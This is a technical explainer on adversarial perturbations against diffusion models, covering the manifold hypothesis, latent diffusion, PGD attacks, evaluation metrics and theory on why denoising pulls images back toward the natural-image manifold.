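# Adversarial perturbations that push images off the natural-image manifold, and what they do to diffusion models

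## Natural images, diffusion models and small perturbations

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes pictures by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. People use these models to generate images from text, to edit photographs and, after some extra training on a handful of pictures, to reproduce a particular face or an artist's style. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels, found by optimisation and often hard for a person to see, that makes a model fail on the image. With a diffusion model, an edit can come out garbled, a model trained on the image can learn the wrong thing from it, or a word can become linked to the wrong kind of picture. Some artists and photographers perturb their own work to cause these failures.

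The usual explanation for why such small changes have such large effects is geometric. On this account, real images lie near the natural-image manifold, a thin, curved region in the space of all possible pixel arrays, and the perturbation pushes an image away from that region to a place where the model has had little or no training. Evaluating this explanation requires some understanding of the manifold, the models, and how people compute perturbations.

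### The manifold hypothesis

A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has a red, a green and a blue brightness for each pixel, or 786,432 numbers in total. Each image of that size is therefore a point in a space of 786,432 dimensions, and almost all points in that space look like television static. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained a network on ImageNet photographs to assign a probability to any greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels. They estimated that about $10^{5180}$ of the $10^{9860}$ possible images resemble ImageNet photographs. A random setting of the pixels would then have roughly one chance in $10^{4680}$ of looking like a photograph.

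The manifold hypothesis is that natural images lie on or near a manifold with far fewer dimensions than there are pixel values. A manifold generalizes the idea of a surface to a set that looks like flat space of some fixed dimension when one zooms in far enough. A crumpled sheet of paper, for example, is two-dimensional although it sits in a three-dimensional room. The rarity of natural images is not enough to support the hypothesis, since rare points could be scattered. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) calls the hypothesis controversial but repeats a second argument for it from Goodfellow and colleagues, that each natural image is surrounded by very similar natural images that can be reached through small changes of contrast or brightness. Rare points that connect smoothly in this way do suggest a surface.

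A standard toy example, used in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025), is a set of 698 pictures of one sculpted face. Each picture has 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 values. Only the camera position (two numbers) and the lighting (one number) vary, so the pictures should lie on a three-dimensional surface. Moving the lamp produces another plausible picture on that surface, so the change is on-manifold. Brightening a single pixel in the middle of the cheek is off-manifold, because no position of lamp and camera produces that picture. *MAD* (2025), which proposes a new way of sampling from diffusion models, makes the same distinction for data in general, with meaningful variation along the manifold and low-magnitude variation at right angles to it.

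Measuring the dimension is hard even for the sculpture, where the answer should be 3. Eight estimators returned values from 3.5 to 25.7, though six of them stayed below 6. For real photographs, nobody knows the right answer. Pope and colleagues estimated it from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. The more dimensions a set has, the more neighbours are added when the search radius doubles. They got between 26 and 43 dimensions for ImageNet images with 150,528 values each. They had first checked the method on synthetic dog pictures from a generator with ten free inputs, where the estimate settled near ten.

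In *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) estimated the dimension from a trained diffusion model and got much larger numbers. For MNIST's handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, their average was about 130, compared with Pope and colleagues' 7 to 13. They argue that neighbour-based methods underestimate the dimension of images, but they also report that their own estimates depend strongly on the network architecture. So there is decent evidence that image data has far fewer dimensions than pixels, but any particular estimate deserves little trust.

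Guth and colleagues found that the local dimension varies enormously between images. A small object on a blank background has a low-dimensional neighbourhood, while a densely textured picture can have one of nearly full dimension, so that almost any slight change to it gives another plausible picture. The dimension varies most for displacements with a mean square between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-2}$, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A change of 8/255 at every pixel, a common size for an adversarial perturbation, has a mean square of about $10^{-3}$ and falls inside that range. If the estimate carries over to larger colour images, the same perturbation could move a patch of clear sky off the manifold but leave a patch of gravel almost on it. Guth and colleagues conclude that their results challenge simple readings of the manifold hypothesis. Work that relies on the hypothesis now states it more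 carefully. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026), for example, places real images near a manifold rather than exactly on one, and calls low dimension an "empirical and conjectural premise".

### How a diffusion model learns and samples

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the recipe that most later models adapt. Training repeats one exercise. Take an image $x_0$ from the training set, pick a step $t$ at random between 1 and 1,000, draw an array $\epsilon$ of Gaussian noise as large as the image, and mix the two:

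$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. With the schedule of Ho and colleagues, the picture's share of the amplitude at step 1,000 is well under one per cent. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the mixture and the step number and has to predict the noise. The loss is the squared error,

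$$\left\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\right\|^2,$$

and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce it.

Sampling runs the other way. It starts from pure noise at step 1,000 and moves down one step at a time by

$$x_{t-1} = a_t\,(x_t - b_t\,\hat\epsilon) + \sigma_t z,$$

where $\hat\epsilon$ is the noise that the network predicts and $z$ is fresh noise. The noise schedule fixes the two coefficients. If $\alpha_t$ is the factor for a single step ($\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of all of them up to $t$), then $b_t = (1-\alpha_t)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, which is small, and $a_t = 1/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, which is slightly more than 1. In words: subtract a small part of the predicted noise, rescale, and add back a little new noise, except at the last step. Later samplers skip most of the thousand steps and give up some quality for speed. The predicted noise is also, after rescaling and a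 change of sign, an estimate of the score, the gradient of the log-density of noisy images, which near the manifold points at right angles to it, according to *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (2022).

A diffusion network can predict the noise, the clean image, or a combination of the two called the velocity, because either the noise or the clean image can be computed from the other and the noisy mixture. Li and He (2025) argue in *Back to Basics* that the choice matters because clean images lie on a low-dimensional manifold, while noise fills every dimension and so lies off it. They embedded two-dimensional data in a 512-dimensional space and trained a network whose layers had only 256 units, too few to carry 512-dimensional noise. Predicting the clean data worked, but predicting noise or velocity failed. They found the same contrast on ImageNet when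 they fed a network large blocks of raw pixels. These results on toy data and real photographs indirectly support the manifold hypothesis.

### Latent diffusion

A pixel-space diffusion model runs this process directly on pixels. Such models need a lot of computation because every step handles every pixel. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) pointed out that most of the bits in a digital image describe detail that people cannot perceive, and that a pixel-space model spends much of its computation on that detail. In their method, an encoder first compresses the image $x$ into a smaller array $z$, the latent code. The denoiser is a diffusion model that adds and removes noise on $z$, with the same squared-error loss as before. A decoder then turns the finished code back into pixels.

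Rombach and colleagues first train the encoder and decoder together, so that the decoded image looks like the original and has realistic local texture. Many different denoisers can then use the same encoder and decoder. A separate network turns the text prompt into a list of vectors, and layers inside the denoiser combine those vectors with the noisy code at every step.

Most of the research on perturbations uses Stable Diffusion, an openly released model. In its early versions, the encoder turns a 512 by 512 image into a code of 64 by 64 positions with 4 numbers each. This reduces the image from 786,432 numbers to 16,384, a factor of 48. Li and He describe latent diffusion as the default choice in the field. In this design, a change to an image's pixels reaches the denoiser only through the encoder, which may shrink or enlarge the change.

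### Perturbations, budgets and a single pixel

A perturbation budget limits how much the altered image can differ from the original. The most common budget caps the change to each pixel value separately. This is a limit on the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest absolute change to any single value. Image files store each red, green or blue value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value move up or down by at most 8. *Pixel is a Barrier* (Xue and Chen, 2024) tests budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255.

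Such a change is small at each pixel but adds up across the image. If all 786,432 values change by 8/255, the image moves a straight-line distance of about 28, where changing one value from black to full brightness is a distance of 1. An optimiser can therefore search a large space of possible changes, with a very large number of directions.

The per-pixel cap is also a poor match for what people see. A change of 8 steps can cause visible blotches on a smooth wall but be invisible in foliage, and shifting the whole picture sideways by one pixel exceeds the cap at every sharp edge, though nobody would notice. The second kind of budget therefore caps perceptual distance. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced the usual measure, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). LPIPS runs both images through a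 network trained for another visual task and compares the internal activations, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. An LPIPS budget allows large changes that barely affect the activations and forbids small ones that affect them strongly.

The standard way to search within a per-pixel budget is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes as the standard benchmark attack for testing defences. One update is

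$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left[\,x^k + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^k)\right)\right].$$

Here $L$ measures the model's failure, such as its error in predicting noise on the image. The gradient's sign shows whether slightly increasing or decreasing each pixel value would raise $L$. The sign function discards the gradient's size, so every value moves by the same step $\eta$, and $\Pi$ then clips the result back inside the budget. To pull the model towards a chosen wrong result, an attacker makes $L$ the distance from that result and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

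With a budget of 8 and a step of 3, a green value that starts at 120 must stay between 112 and 128. If the gradient is positive for the first two updates, the value rises to 123 and then to 126. A third positive gradient would raise it to 129, which is over the budget, so clipping returns it to 128. By then the other pixels have changed too, which changes the slope of the loss. If the gradient at this pixel is now negative, the fourth update lowers the value to 125. Every other value in the image is updated at the same time, typically for tens or hundreds of rounds. Values near either end of the scale have less room to move, so one that starts at 252 can rise only to 255, whatever the budget.

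Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, which an image's owner usually has only for openly released models. The owner therefore computes the perturbation on an open model and relies on it working on others.

### Three ways a perturbed image reaches a model

The first is as the input to an edit. The user supplies a picture and a prompt, say a portrait and "a person in a snowstorm". The software encodes the picture, adds noise up to some intermediate step, and then denoises from that step as usual, conditioned on the prompt. The more noise it adds, the less of the portrait survives and the more the prompt determines the result. A related kind of edit regenerates only a masked part of the picture and keeps the rest. Neither kind changes the model's weights, so a perturbation computed on those weights is applied to the network it was made for.

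The second is fine-tuning, or personalisation, in which someone trains a finished model further on perhaps three to five pictures of a subject so that it can place the subject in new scenes. Textual inversion keeps the model's weights fixed. The user invents a new word, and training adjusts only the vector that represents it (768 numbers in early Stable Diffusion) until prompts containing the word help the denoiser predict noise on the user's pictures. DreamBooth changes the denoiser's weights, which number in the hundreds of millions. It ties the subject to a rare string of letters followed by an ordinary noun, such as "dog". To keep the model from turning every dog into this one, it also trains on dog pictures that the model made before fine-tuning. Perturbed pictures can alter the whole denoiser in DreamBooth but only a single vector in textual inversion. However, the perturbation has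 to keep working as DreamBooth changes the weights.

Finally, an image can enter a large training set. DeepFloyd IF, a pixel-space model that Xue and Chen use, was trained on 1.2 billion image-caption pairs. Four perturbed portraits can make up an entire fine-tuning set, but they would be a negligible part of a training set that size. Poisoning such a large set, which means adding altered images so that the resulting model misbehaves, therefore requires either a great many images or a narrow target, such as the meaning of one uncommon word.

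Which actions count as "attack" and "defence" depends on who is writing. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, take the model's side, treating manipulated inputs and poisoned data as attacks and whatever restores the model's behaviour as a countermeasure. Xue and Chen call perturbations on an artist's pictures "protection", but present a method for removing them. It is clearer to say that image owners perturb images, and to call a perturbation protective when they use it to hinder editing or training. Model users and trainers purify images, meaning that they process them to remove a perturbation, or filter perturbed images out of the data. "Attack" can then keep its narrow technical sense of optimising a perturbation against a model, whoever does it and for whatever reason.

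### Measuring the damage

Experiments in this field report a few standard scores, and the owner of an image wants most of them to come out badly.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of images. It passes both sets through an image classifier called Inception, fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each set, and computes

$$\left\|\mu_1-\mu_2\right\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

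from the two means and covariances. Lower values mean more similar sets. FID cannot judge a single picture, it is unreliable for small sets, and its value depends on the reference. The model of Ho and colleagues scored 3.17 against the images it had trained on and 5.24 against held-out test images. In the editing experiments of Xue and Chen, edits of entirely clean pictures scored 45 with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 186 with the first stage of DeepFloyd IF. A raw FID after perturbation means little, then, without the same model's score on clean images beside it.

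SSIM (structural similarity) compares two images window by window on local brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 when they are identical. It depends on exact alignment, so a shift too slight to bother a viewer can lower the score. This makes it awkward for judging edits, since a good edit may move an arm or a tree. Zhang and colleagues found that SSIM matches human judgments of similarity much less well than deep-network features do. Per-pixel distance also does poorly, since blurring a picture can make it look very different while adding little squared error.

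LPIPS rests on better evidence. Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgements, mostly by asking people which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. The patches were only 64 by 64 pixels, partly to keep the meaning of the scene from affecting the judgements. LPIPS therefore measures low-level similarity, and it can be low even when an edited portrait shows a different person. The distortions included noise, blur, compression and artefacts from image-processing networks, but none were optimised against the metric. A low LPIPS is therefore weaker evidence that a perturbation is invisible when the perturbation was optimised under an LPIPS limit.

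CLIP similarity measures similarity in meaning, which LPIPS leaves out. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for pictures and one for text, trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. The score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Researchers use it to check whether an edit matches its prompt, or whether two pictures show the same sort of thing. It is fairly insensitive to surface quality, so an edit that recognisably shows a person in a snowstorm can still score well even if a woven texture covers the picture and makes it unusable.

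## What theory predicts when an image leaves the manifold

If natural images lie exactly on a smooth manifold and a diffusion model has learned the score perfectly, then at low noise the model provably moves an image that is slightly off the manifold back to it. This is a problem for the theory that adversarial perturbations work by pushing images off the manifold, because a displacement that denoising removes should do no damage. In latent diffusion, the encoder may resolve this problem, but so far the argument for that is an illustration, not a proof.

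### The pull back to the manifold

Write $x$ for a noisy image near the manifold, $\Pi(x)$ for the closest point on the manifold, and $h$ for the variance of the noise. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis*, prove that for small $h$ the score is

$$s(x) = -\frac{x-\Pi(x)}{h} + b(x) + O(h).$$

The first term points from $x$ to the closest point on the manifold, and its length is the distance to that point divided by the noise variance. At a distance of 0.1, the length is 10 when the variance is 0.01 and 1,000 when it is 0.0001. The second term, $b(x)$, stays bounded however small the noise becomes. It points mainly along the manifold, towards places where images are more common, but curvature adds a component that can point off the manifold.

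The two terms differ in size because they depend differently on the noise variance $h$. Around a flat sheet, Gaussian noise has a density proportional to $\exp(-r^2/2h)$ at distance $r$, so the slope of its logarithm is $-r/h$, which grows in magnitude as $h$ shrinks. The density of images along the sheet hardly depends on $h$, so its slope stays about the same.

To get a denoised image, one multiplies the score by $h$ and adds the result to $x$. Apart from a rescaling that is negligible at low noise, this gives the average of all the clean images that could have produced $x$. The factor $h$ cancels the $1/h$ in the pull:

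$$x + h\,s(x) = \Pi(x) + O(h).$$

A single jump to the predicted clean image is therefore approximately a projection onto the manifold, though practical samplers take many partial steps instead. A huge score off the manifold produces a move just long enough to bring the image back, so it is not a malfunction.

Several groups have proved parts of this. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data* that the split is exact at every noise level when the data lie on a flat subspace, and they credit a 2023 paper by Chen and colleagues with the same formula. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* proves that, for curved manifolds, the score's direction converges to the direction of the closest point on the manifold. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) expand the log-density in *When Scores Learn Geometry* and find that the shape of the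 manifold enters at order $1/h$, while the density of images along it enters only at order 1.

*Landing with the Score* (Kharitenko, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives a single bound on the gap between the denoised image and the projection that holds for every point in a tube around the manifold. It also proves that, at a point on the manifold, the derivative of the denoising step tends to the projection onto the tangent space, the flat space that best fits the manifold there. The derivative describes what happens to a small perturbation, so denoising removes the part at right angles to the manifold and keeps the part along it.

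Huang and colleagues assume a smooth manifold that has no edges and fits in a bounded region, with a smooth density that is positive everywhere on it. Their formula covers images within half the manifold's reach, which is the largest distance within which every point has a single closest point on the manifold. The reach of a circle is its radius, because the centre is equally close to every point of the circle, and a tiny move away from the centre can make any of them the closest.

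Errors in the learned score disrupt the pull toward the manifold less than they disrupt the density along it. Li, Shen and colleagues show that samples still concentrate on the manifold even if the error grows as the noise shrinks, as long as it grows more slowly than $1/h$. The error must shrink to zero for the samples to have the right density along the manifold. *When and how can inexact generative models still sample from the data manifold?* (2025) similarly finds, by another route, that small learning errors shift samples along the data's support and not away from it. If this holds for real models, denoising a perturbed photograph is more likely to produce a plausible picture than to recover the original.

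### A line in a plane

A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Let an "image" consist of two numbers, $u$ and $v$. Natural images have $v = 0$, so they lie on a line, and $u$ follows a standard normal distribution. Now add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5, or variance 0.25, to both numbers. The noisy $u$ has variance 1.25 and the noisy $v$ has variance 0.25, so the score is

$$\left(-\frac{u}{1.25},\; -\frac{v}{0.25}\right) = (-0.8u,\; -4v).$$

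Multiplying by 0.25 and adding the result to $(u, v)$ gives the denoiser:

$$(u, v) \;\mapsto\; (u - 0.2u,\; v - v) = (0.8u,\; 0).$$

If a perturbation moves the natural image $(1, 0)$ off the line to $(1, 0.3)$, the denoiser returns $(0.8, 0)$, the same output as for the clean image. If it moves the image along the line to $(1.3, 0)$ instead, the denoiser returns $(1.04, 0)$, so 0.24 of the 0.3 shift remains. Adding the same random noise to the clean and perturbed images first does not change these differences between outputs, because the denoiser is linear. The contrast is greater at a lower noise level. With standard deviation 0.1, the pull is $-100v$ and the denoiser maps $(u, v)$ to about $(0.99u, 0)$.

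If real models worked like this example, off-manifold perturbations would do the least harm, because only changes along the manifold would last. Those changes turn one plausible picture into another, which a person might well notice. But barely visible changes do spoil edits, so the example must be missing something, most obviously the encoder in the case of latent diffusion.

### Adding an encoder

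Suppose an encoder turns each image into a single number, $z = u + 10v$. For natural images $v$ is 0, so $z = u$, and a decoder that maps $z$ to $(z, 0)$ reproduces every natural image. The latent denoiser trains on values of $z$ that follow a standard normal distribution, so at a noise level of 0.5 it maps $z$ to $0.8z$.

Perturbing the image $(0, 0)$ by $v = 0.06$, a little under 16/255, moves its code from 0 to 0.6. The latent denoiser reduces the code to 0.48, and the decoder produces $(0.48, 0)$. A pixel-space denoiser would return $(0, 0)$ for the same perturbed image. The latent denoiser is working correctly, since 0.6 is also the correct code for the natural image $(0.6, 0)$.

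This example is only an illustration, with an arbitrary factor of 10, but it shows that good reconstruction does not protect an encoder. The encoder $z = u + cv$ reproduces natural images perfectly for any $c$, because the training images never vary in $v$. In a real network, the architecture and training procedure must limit $c$ somehow, but we can only learn by how much from experiments. The evidence on Stable Diffusion is mixed. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that attacks become much weaker without the encoder's gradients, while *VOID* (2026) reports that the encoder's main output attenuates protective perturbations.

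The effect of a perturbation also depends on whether it has been optimised. Suppose one number in the code depends equally on 10,000 pixel values. If an optimiser moves each value slightly in the direction that raises this number, the effect is 10,000 times that of moving one. If each value moves up or down at random by the same amount, most of the changes cancel, and the typical effect is only 100 times that of moving one. An encoder can therefore be quite stable under random noise and still respond strongly to an optimised perturbation of the same size.

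### The pixel manifold and the latent manifold

In the example, the perturbed image leaves the line of natural images, but its code is still ordinary. "Off-manifold" can therefore mean two things in latent diffusion. An image can leave the pixel manifold, near which natural images lie, and a code can leave the latent manifold, the set of codes that the encoder gives to natural images. *Dual-Manifold Variational Autoencoders* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction.

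Both departures can happen at once. If the encoder has a second output, so that the code is $(u + 10v,\; 5v)$, the codes of natural images lie on a line in a plane. The perturbation $v = 0.06$ moves the code by 0.6 along that line and by 0.3 off it. The latent denoiser removes the 0.3 but keeps 0.48 of the 0.6.

The theorems, applied in latent space, thus predict that the most damaging perturbations move an image off the pixel manifold but move its code along the latent manifold. On this account, the damage occurs because the encoder gives the perturbed image a code that belongs to a different natural image, which leaves the denoiser nothing to correct, and not because the image is far from the pixel manifold. An experiment would therefore need to examine the codes to confirm the prediction, since finding perturbed images far from the pixel manifold is not enough.

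### Why small departures in latent space can matter

A departure from the latent manifold could still do harm if some of it reaches the decoder, which can happen when the denoiser is inaccurate. Several papers from 2026 argue that decoders respond badly to such departures. These papers deal with errors that arise during image generation, not with adversarial perturbations, but the decoder applies the same function to a displaced code whatever displaced it.

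Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models*, blame the way people train the encoder and decoder. For each number in the code, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and training decodes a random draw from that distribution. A penalty, the KL term, pulls the distribution towards a standard normal one. Because a strong penalty blurs the reconstructions, developers usually give it a tiny weight, such as $10^{-6}$. When $\sigma$ is small, the expected reconstruction error is approximately

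$$\left\|x - D(\mu)\right\|^2 + \sigma^2\, T(\mu),$$

where $D$ is the decoder and $T(\mu)$ measures how strongly its output responds to small changes in the code. The second term favours a smaller $\sigma$, and almost nothing opposes it. In their experiment with a weight of $10^{-6}$, the variance fell to about $10^{-8}$. The decoder then trains only on codes that lie almost exactly on the latent manifold, and its output a short distance away is anyone's guess.

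Li, Zhou and colleagues replace the KL term with a penalty of roughly $\lambda/\sigma^2$. Minimizing the total loss gives $\sigma = (\lambda/T(\mu))^{1/4}$, so the variance stays above zero and is smaller where the decoder is more sensitive. The FID of the generated images improved from 23.12 to 18.90. Strengthening the KL term instead did not improve the FID. A KL weight of 1 gave about the same variance as the new penalty (0.07 versus 0.06), but the FID stayed at 23.18, and a weight of 8 made it worse. So a thin latent manifold cannot be the whole problem. They think the improvement comes from adapting the variance to the decoder, although the version with a KL weight of 1 also had worse reconstructions.

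The number of dimensions may also matter. If natural images form a $d$-dimensional manifold and the code has $N$ numbers, then $N - d$ independent directions lead off the latent manifold. Chen, Wang and colleagues argue that adding channels to the code without a stronger constraint lets the encoder scatter fine detail across these directions, and generated codes then easily drift off the manifold. They instead tie the large code to a smaller, smoother one during training.

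Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder*, tested the decoder's role on two-dimensional data inside a larger latent space, using a decoder whose response to off-manifold directions they could adjust. Extra dimensions made little difference when the response was zero, but with a strong response and 128 dimensions, small errors added up and destroyed the generated shape. Because they chose the response by hand, this shows what a sensitive decoder would do, not that real ones are sensitive. Their own autoencoder, whose codes have 768 channels, provides some direct evidence of sensitivity, since noise of size 0.1 in the code caused visible artefacts. Training the decoder further on noisy codes made it more robust.

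Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Information Is Not Implementation*, measured how strongly decoders respond to equal-sized errors in different directions. For codes from DINOv2 and SigLIP2, two general-purpose image encoders, the mean squared response was about ten times as large in directions the codes barely occupy as in their main directions. The decoder's design also matters. In *RAC* (2026), the output of a four-step decoder drifted 44.6 to 80.2 per cent less under noisy codes than that of a small single-step decoder, though the two used different kinds of code.

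It is hard to say how much of this applies to Stable Diffusion. The latent code in its early versions has only four channels, so it has fewer spare directions at each position than a code with 768. But these experiments used random noise or sampling errors, and an optimiser could find worse displacements of the same size.

### Where the theorems stop

Nobody knows the shape of the real image manifold, so nobody can check whether it meets the theorems' conditions. The condition on the reach is demanding because distances in pixel space are large. A budget of 8/255 can move a 512 by 512 image by about 28, so the reach would have to exceed 56 for Huang and colleagues' formula to cover every change within that budget. Zhang, Huang and colleagues point out that the image must also stay within range after random noise is added. Noise with a standard deviation of only 0.05 per value already has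 a length of about 44, and an edit usually starts from much more noise than that. According to their analysis, the score at high noise becomes a weighted average of pulls towards many flat pieces of the manifold, and projection onto the closest point no longer describes it.

Real images probably also lie near a manifold rather than exactly on it. *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Yeats, Jacobson and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by giving the manifold a thickness. If $v$ in the line example has a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of being exactly 0, the denoiser keeps a fraction $0.01/(0.01+h)$ of any displacement in $v$. This fraction is 4 per cent at a noise level of 0.5 but 80 per cent at 0.05. A thick manifold therefore lets small off-manifold displacements through at low noise, where the projection result is most accurate for an infinitely thin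 one.

The learned score can be accurate when the manifold is simple. In *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, networks were trained on spheres of 10 and 50 dimensions inside a 100-dimensional space. Their score vectors had almost no component along 11 and 51 directions, respectively, compared with 10 and 50 for a perfect score.

Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, trained denoisers on 100,000 small greyscale photographs of faces. Denoising moved heavily corrupted pictures much closer to the originals, but it barely helped at a noise level of 0.05, and below that the output was further from the original than the noisy input. An exact denoiser should on average do at least as well as leaving the picture alone, so this looks like error in the learned score. Near the manifold, at a noise level of 0.001, the denoising directions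 of two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces had a cosine similarity of only 0.55. A perturbation of 8/255 is about 0.03 per pixel, which is within the range where these networks failed. But Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that trained diffusion models shrink off-manifold differences far more than on-manifold ones, even though the outputs end up further from the clean image.

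Random noise is a poor stand-in for an adversarial perturbation. Training reduces the score's average error on noisy natural images, but Kharitenko and colleagues' guarantees for algorithms that use a learned score require a small error at every point near the manifold, an assumption they call "rather strong". Even when the average error is small, the error at some points can be large, and an optimiser searches for those points. None of these theorems covers the encoder either, so if an optimised perturbation made the encoder produce a wrong but plausible code, even a perfect latent denoiser would preserve it.

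## Measuring whether perturbed images lie off the manifold

Nobody can directly measure a photograph's distance from the natural-image manifold, because the manifold's shape is unknown. Researchers have instead made artificial data with a known manifold, or approximated the real one with neighbouring images, principal components or a generative model. Most of them studied image classifiers, where an attack succeeds if it changes the label the network gives an image. Their results show fairly clearly that ordinary adversarial perturbations point off the manifold, but almost any small change to an image does too, so the results don't establish that this is why the perturbations work.

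### Distance to the manifold

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) made a dataset whose manifold they knew. Each image shows one of ten letters in one of 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated, and drawn on 28 by 28 pixels. For a given letter and typeface, the six numbers that describe these transformations determine the image, so the possible images form a six-dimensional manifold in the 784-dimensional space of pixel values.

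They attacked a classifier with PGD, stopping as soon as the label changed. Then they searched for the six numbers that produced the picture closest to the adversarial example. The search almost always led back to the original picture, so the adversarial example's distance from the manifold was about the length of the perturbation. This means the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the manifold.

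No such program exists for EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, so the researchers treated the flat space through each image and its 50 nearest neighbours as the local manifold. The distance from the perturbed image to this space again roughly matched the length of the perturbation.

A right angle between the perturbation and the manifold cannot show that the optimiser favoured off-manifold directions, because random noise would have given nearly the same result. On average, a random direction in $n$ dimensions has only a fraction $k/n$ of its squared length inside a given $k$-dimensional flat space. With 6 dimensions out of 784, a random perturbation would move an image away from the manifold by 99.6 per cent of the perturbation's length. With the 50 neighbours, the figure is 97 per cent.

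Stutz and colleagues also looked for adversarial examples on the manifold. For each class of real images, they trained a generative model, encoded a test image, adjusted its code to raise the classifier's loss, and decoded the result. This produced adversarial examples, but they were much harder to find than normal ones. The changes made visual sense, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. More training data reduced the success rate of on-manifold attacks in step with the ordinary test error, but had little effect on normal attacks. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, the mistakes any classifier makes on new data, and that normal adversarial examples are a separate problem.

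### Attacks forced on or off the manifold

A more direct test is to confine the attack to one set of directions and measure how large a perturbation it needs to succeed. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, did this to support a theory of how classifiers learn. On their account, training first brings the boundary between two classes very close to the image manifold, then makes shallow dimples in the boundary so that each training image ends up on the correct side. The nearest point on the wrong side is then a short distance off the manifold.

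They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder. To find the directions along the manifold at an image, they encoded the image, slightly changed each number in the code, and recorded how the decoded image changed. These changes span a flat approximation to the manifold near that image. During a PGD attack, they projected every gradient step either onto this flat space or onto the directions perpendicular to it.

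The table gives the average distance to an adversarial example as a multiple of the distance for an unrestricted attack. The "by dimension count" column gives a benchmark, $\sqrt{n/k}$, which assumes that the classifier is linear near the image and that its gradient points in a random direction. Only $k/n$ of the gradient's squared length would then lie along the manifold, so an attack confined to the manifold would have to go $\sqrt{n/k}$ times as far.

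| Images | Pixel values ($n$) | Manifold dimensions ($k$) | Off-manifold attack | On-manifold attack | On-manifold, by dimension count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 1.03 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 1.01 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 1.02 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

An attack that could only move off the manifold had to go barely further than an unrestricted one, while an attack confined to the manifold had to go roughly four to six times as far. The number of directions available to each attack predicts most of that gap. On CIFAR-10, the off-manifold attack had 2,944 directions and the on-manifold attack had 128. CIFAR-10 was also the only case where the on-manifold attack had to go further than predicted, which would suggest that the classifier is more sensitive to off-manifold directions there.

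Shamir and colleagues also compared unrestricted adversarial perturbations with random vectors and found the same pattern. The adversarial perturbations pointed further off the manifold than the random vectors on CIFAR-10, but less far off it on MNIST and ImageNet.

Their approximation is also rough. On CIFAR-10, an image was on average 7.9 from the autoencoder's copy of it, but only about 0.3 from the nearest adversarial example. On ImageNet, the distances were 38.8 and about 0.15. The flat space is the one at the copy, and they assume it has the same orientation at the original. The approximation still captures something real, since the on-manifold part of one perturbation turned the grass under a plane blue when the target label was "ship".

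### Failures without leaving the manifold

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, showed that a classifier can have adversarial examples on the manifold itself. Their data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier predicts which sphere a point is on. After training on 50 million points, a network made no errors on 20 million random test points. They then attacked it with PGD, rescaling the point to its original length after every step to keep it on its sphere. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average only 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

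They also proved that this does not depend on the network. If a classifier has accuracy $p$ on the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. An accuracy of 99 per cent in 500 dimensions gives 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Even if all the errors sit together in a cap around one pole, a cap with 1 per cent of the surface reaches almost to the equator, and nearly every point on a high-dimensional sphere is close to the equator.

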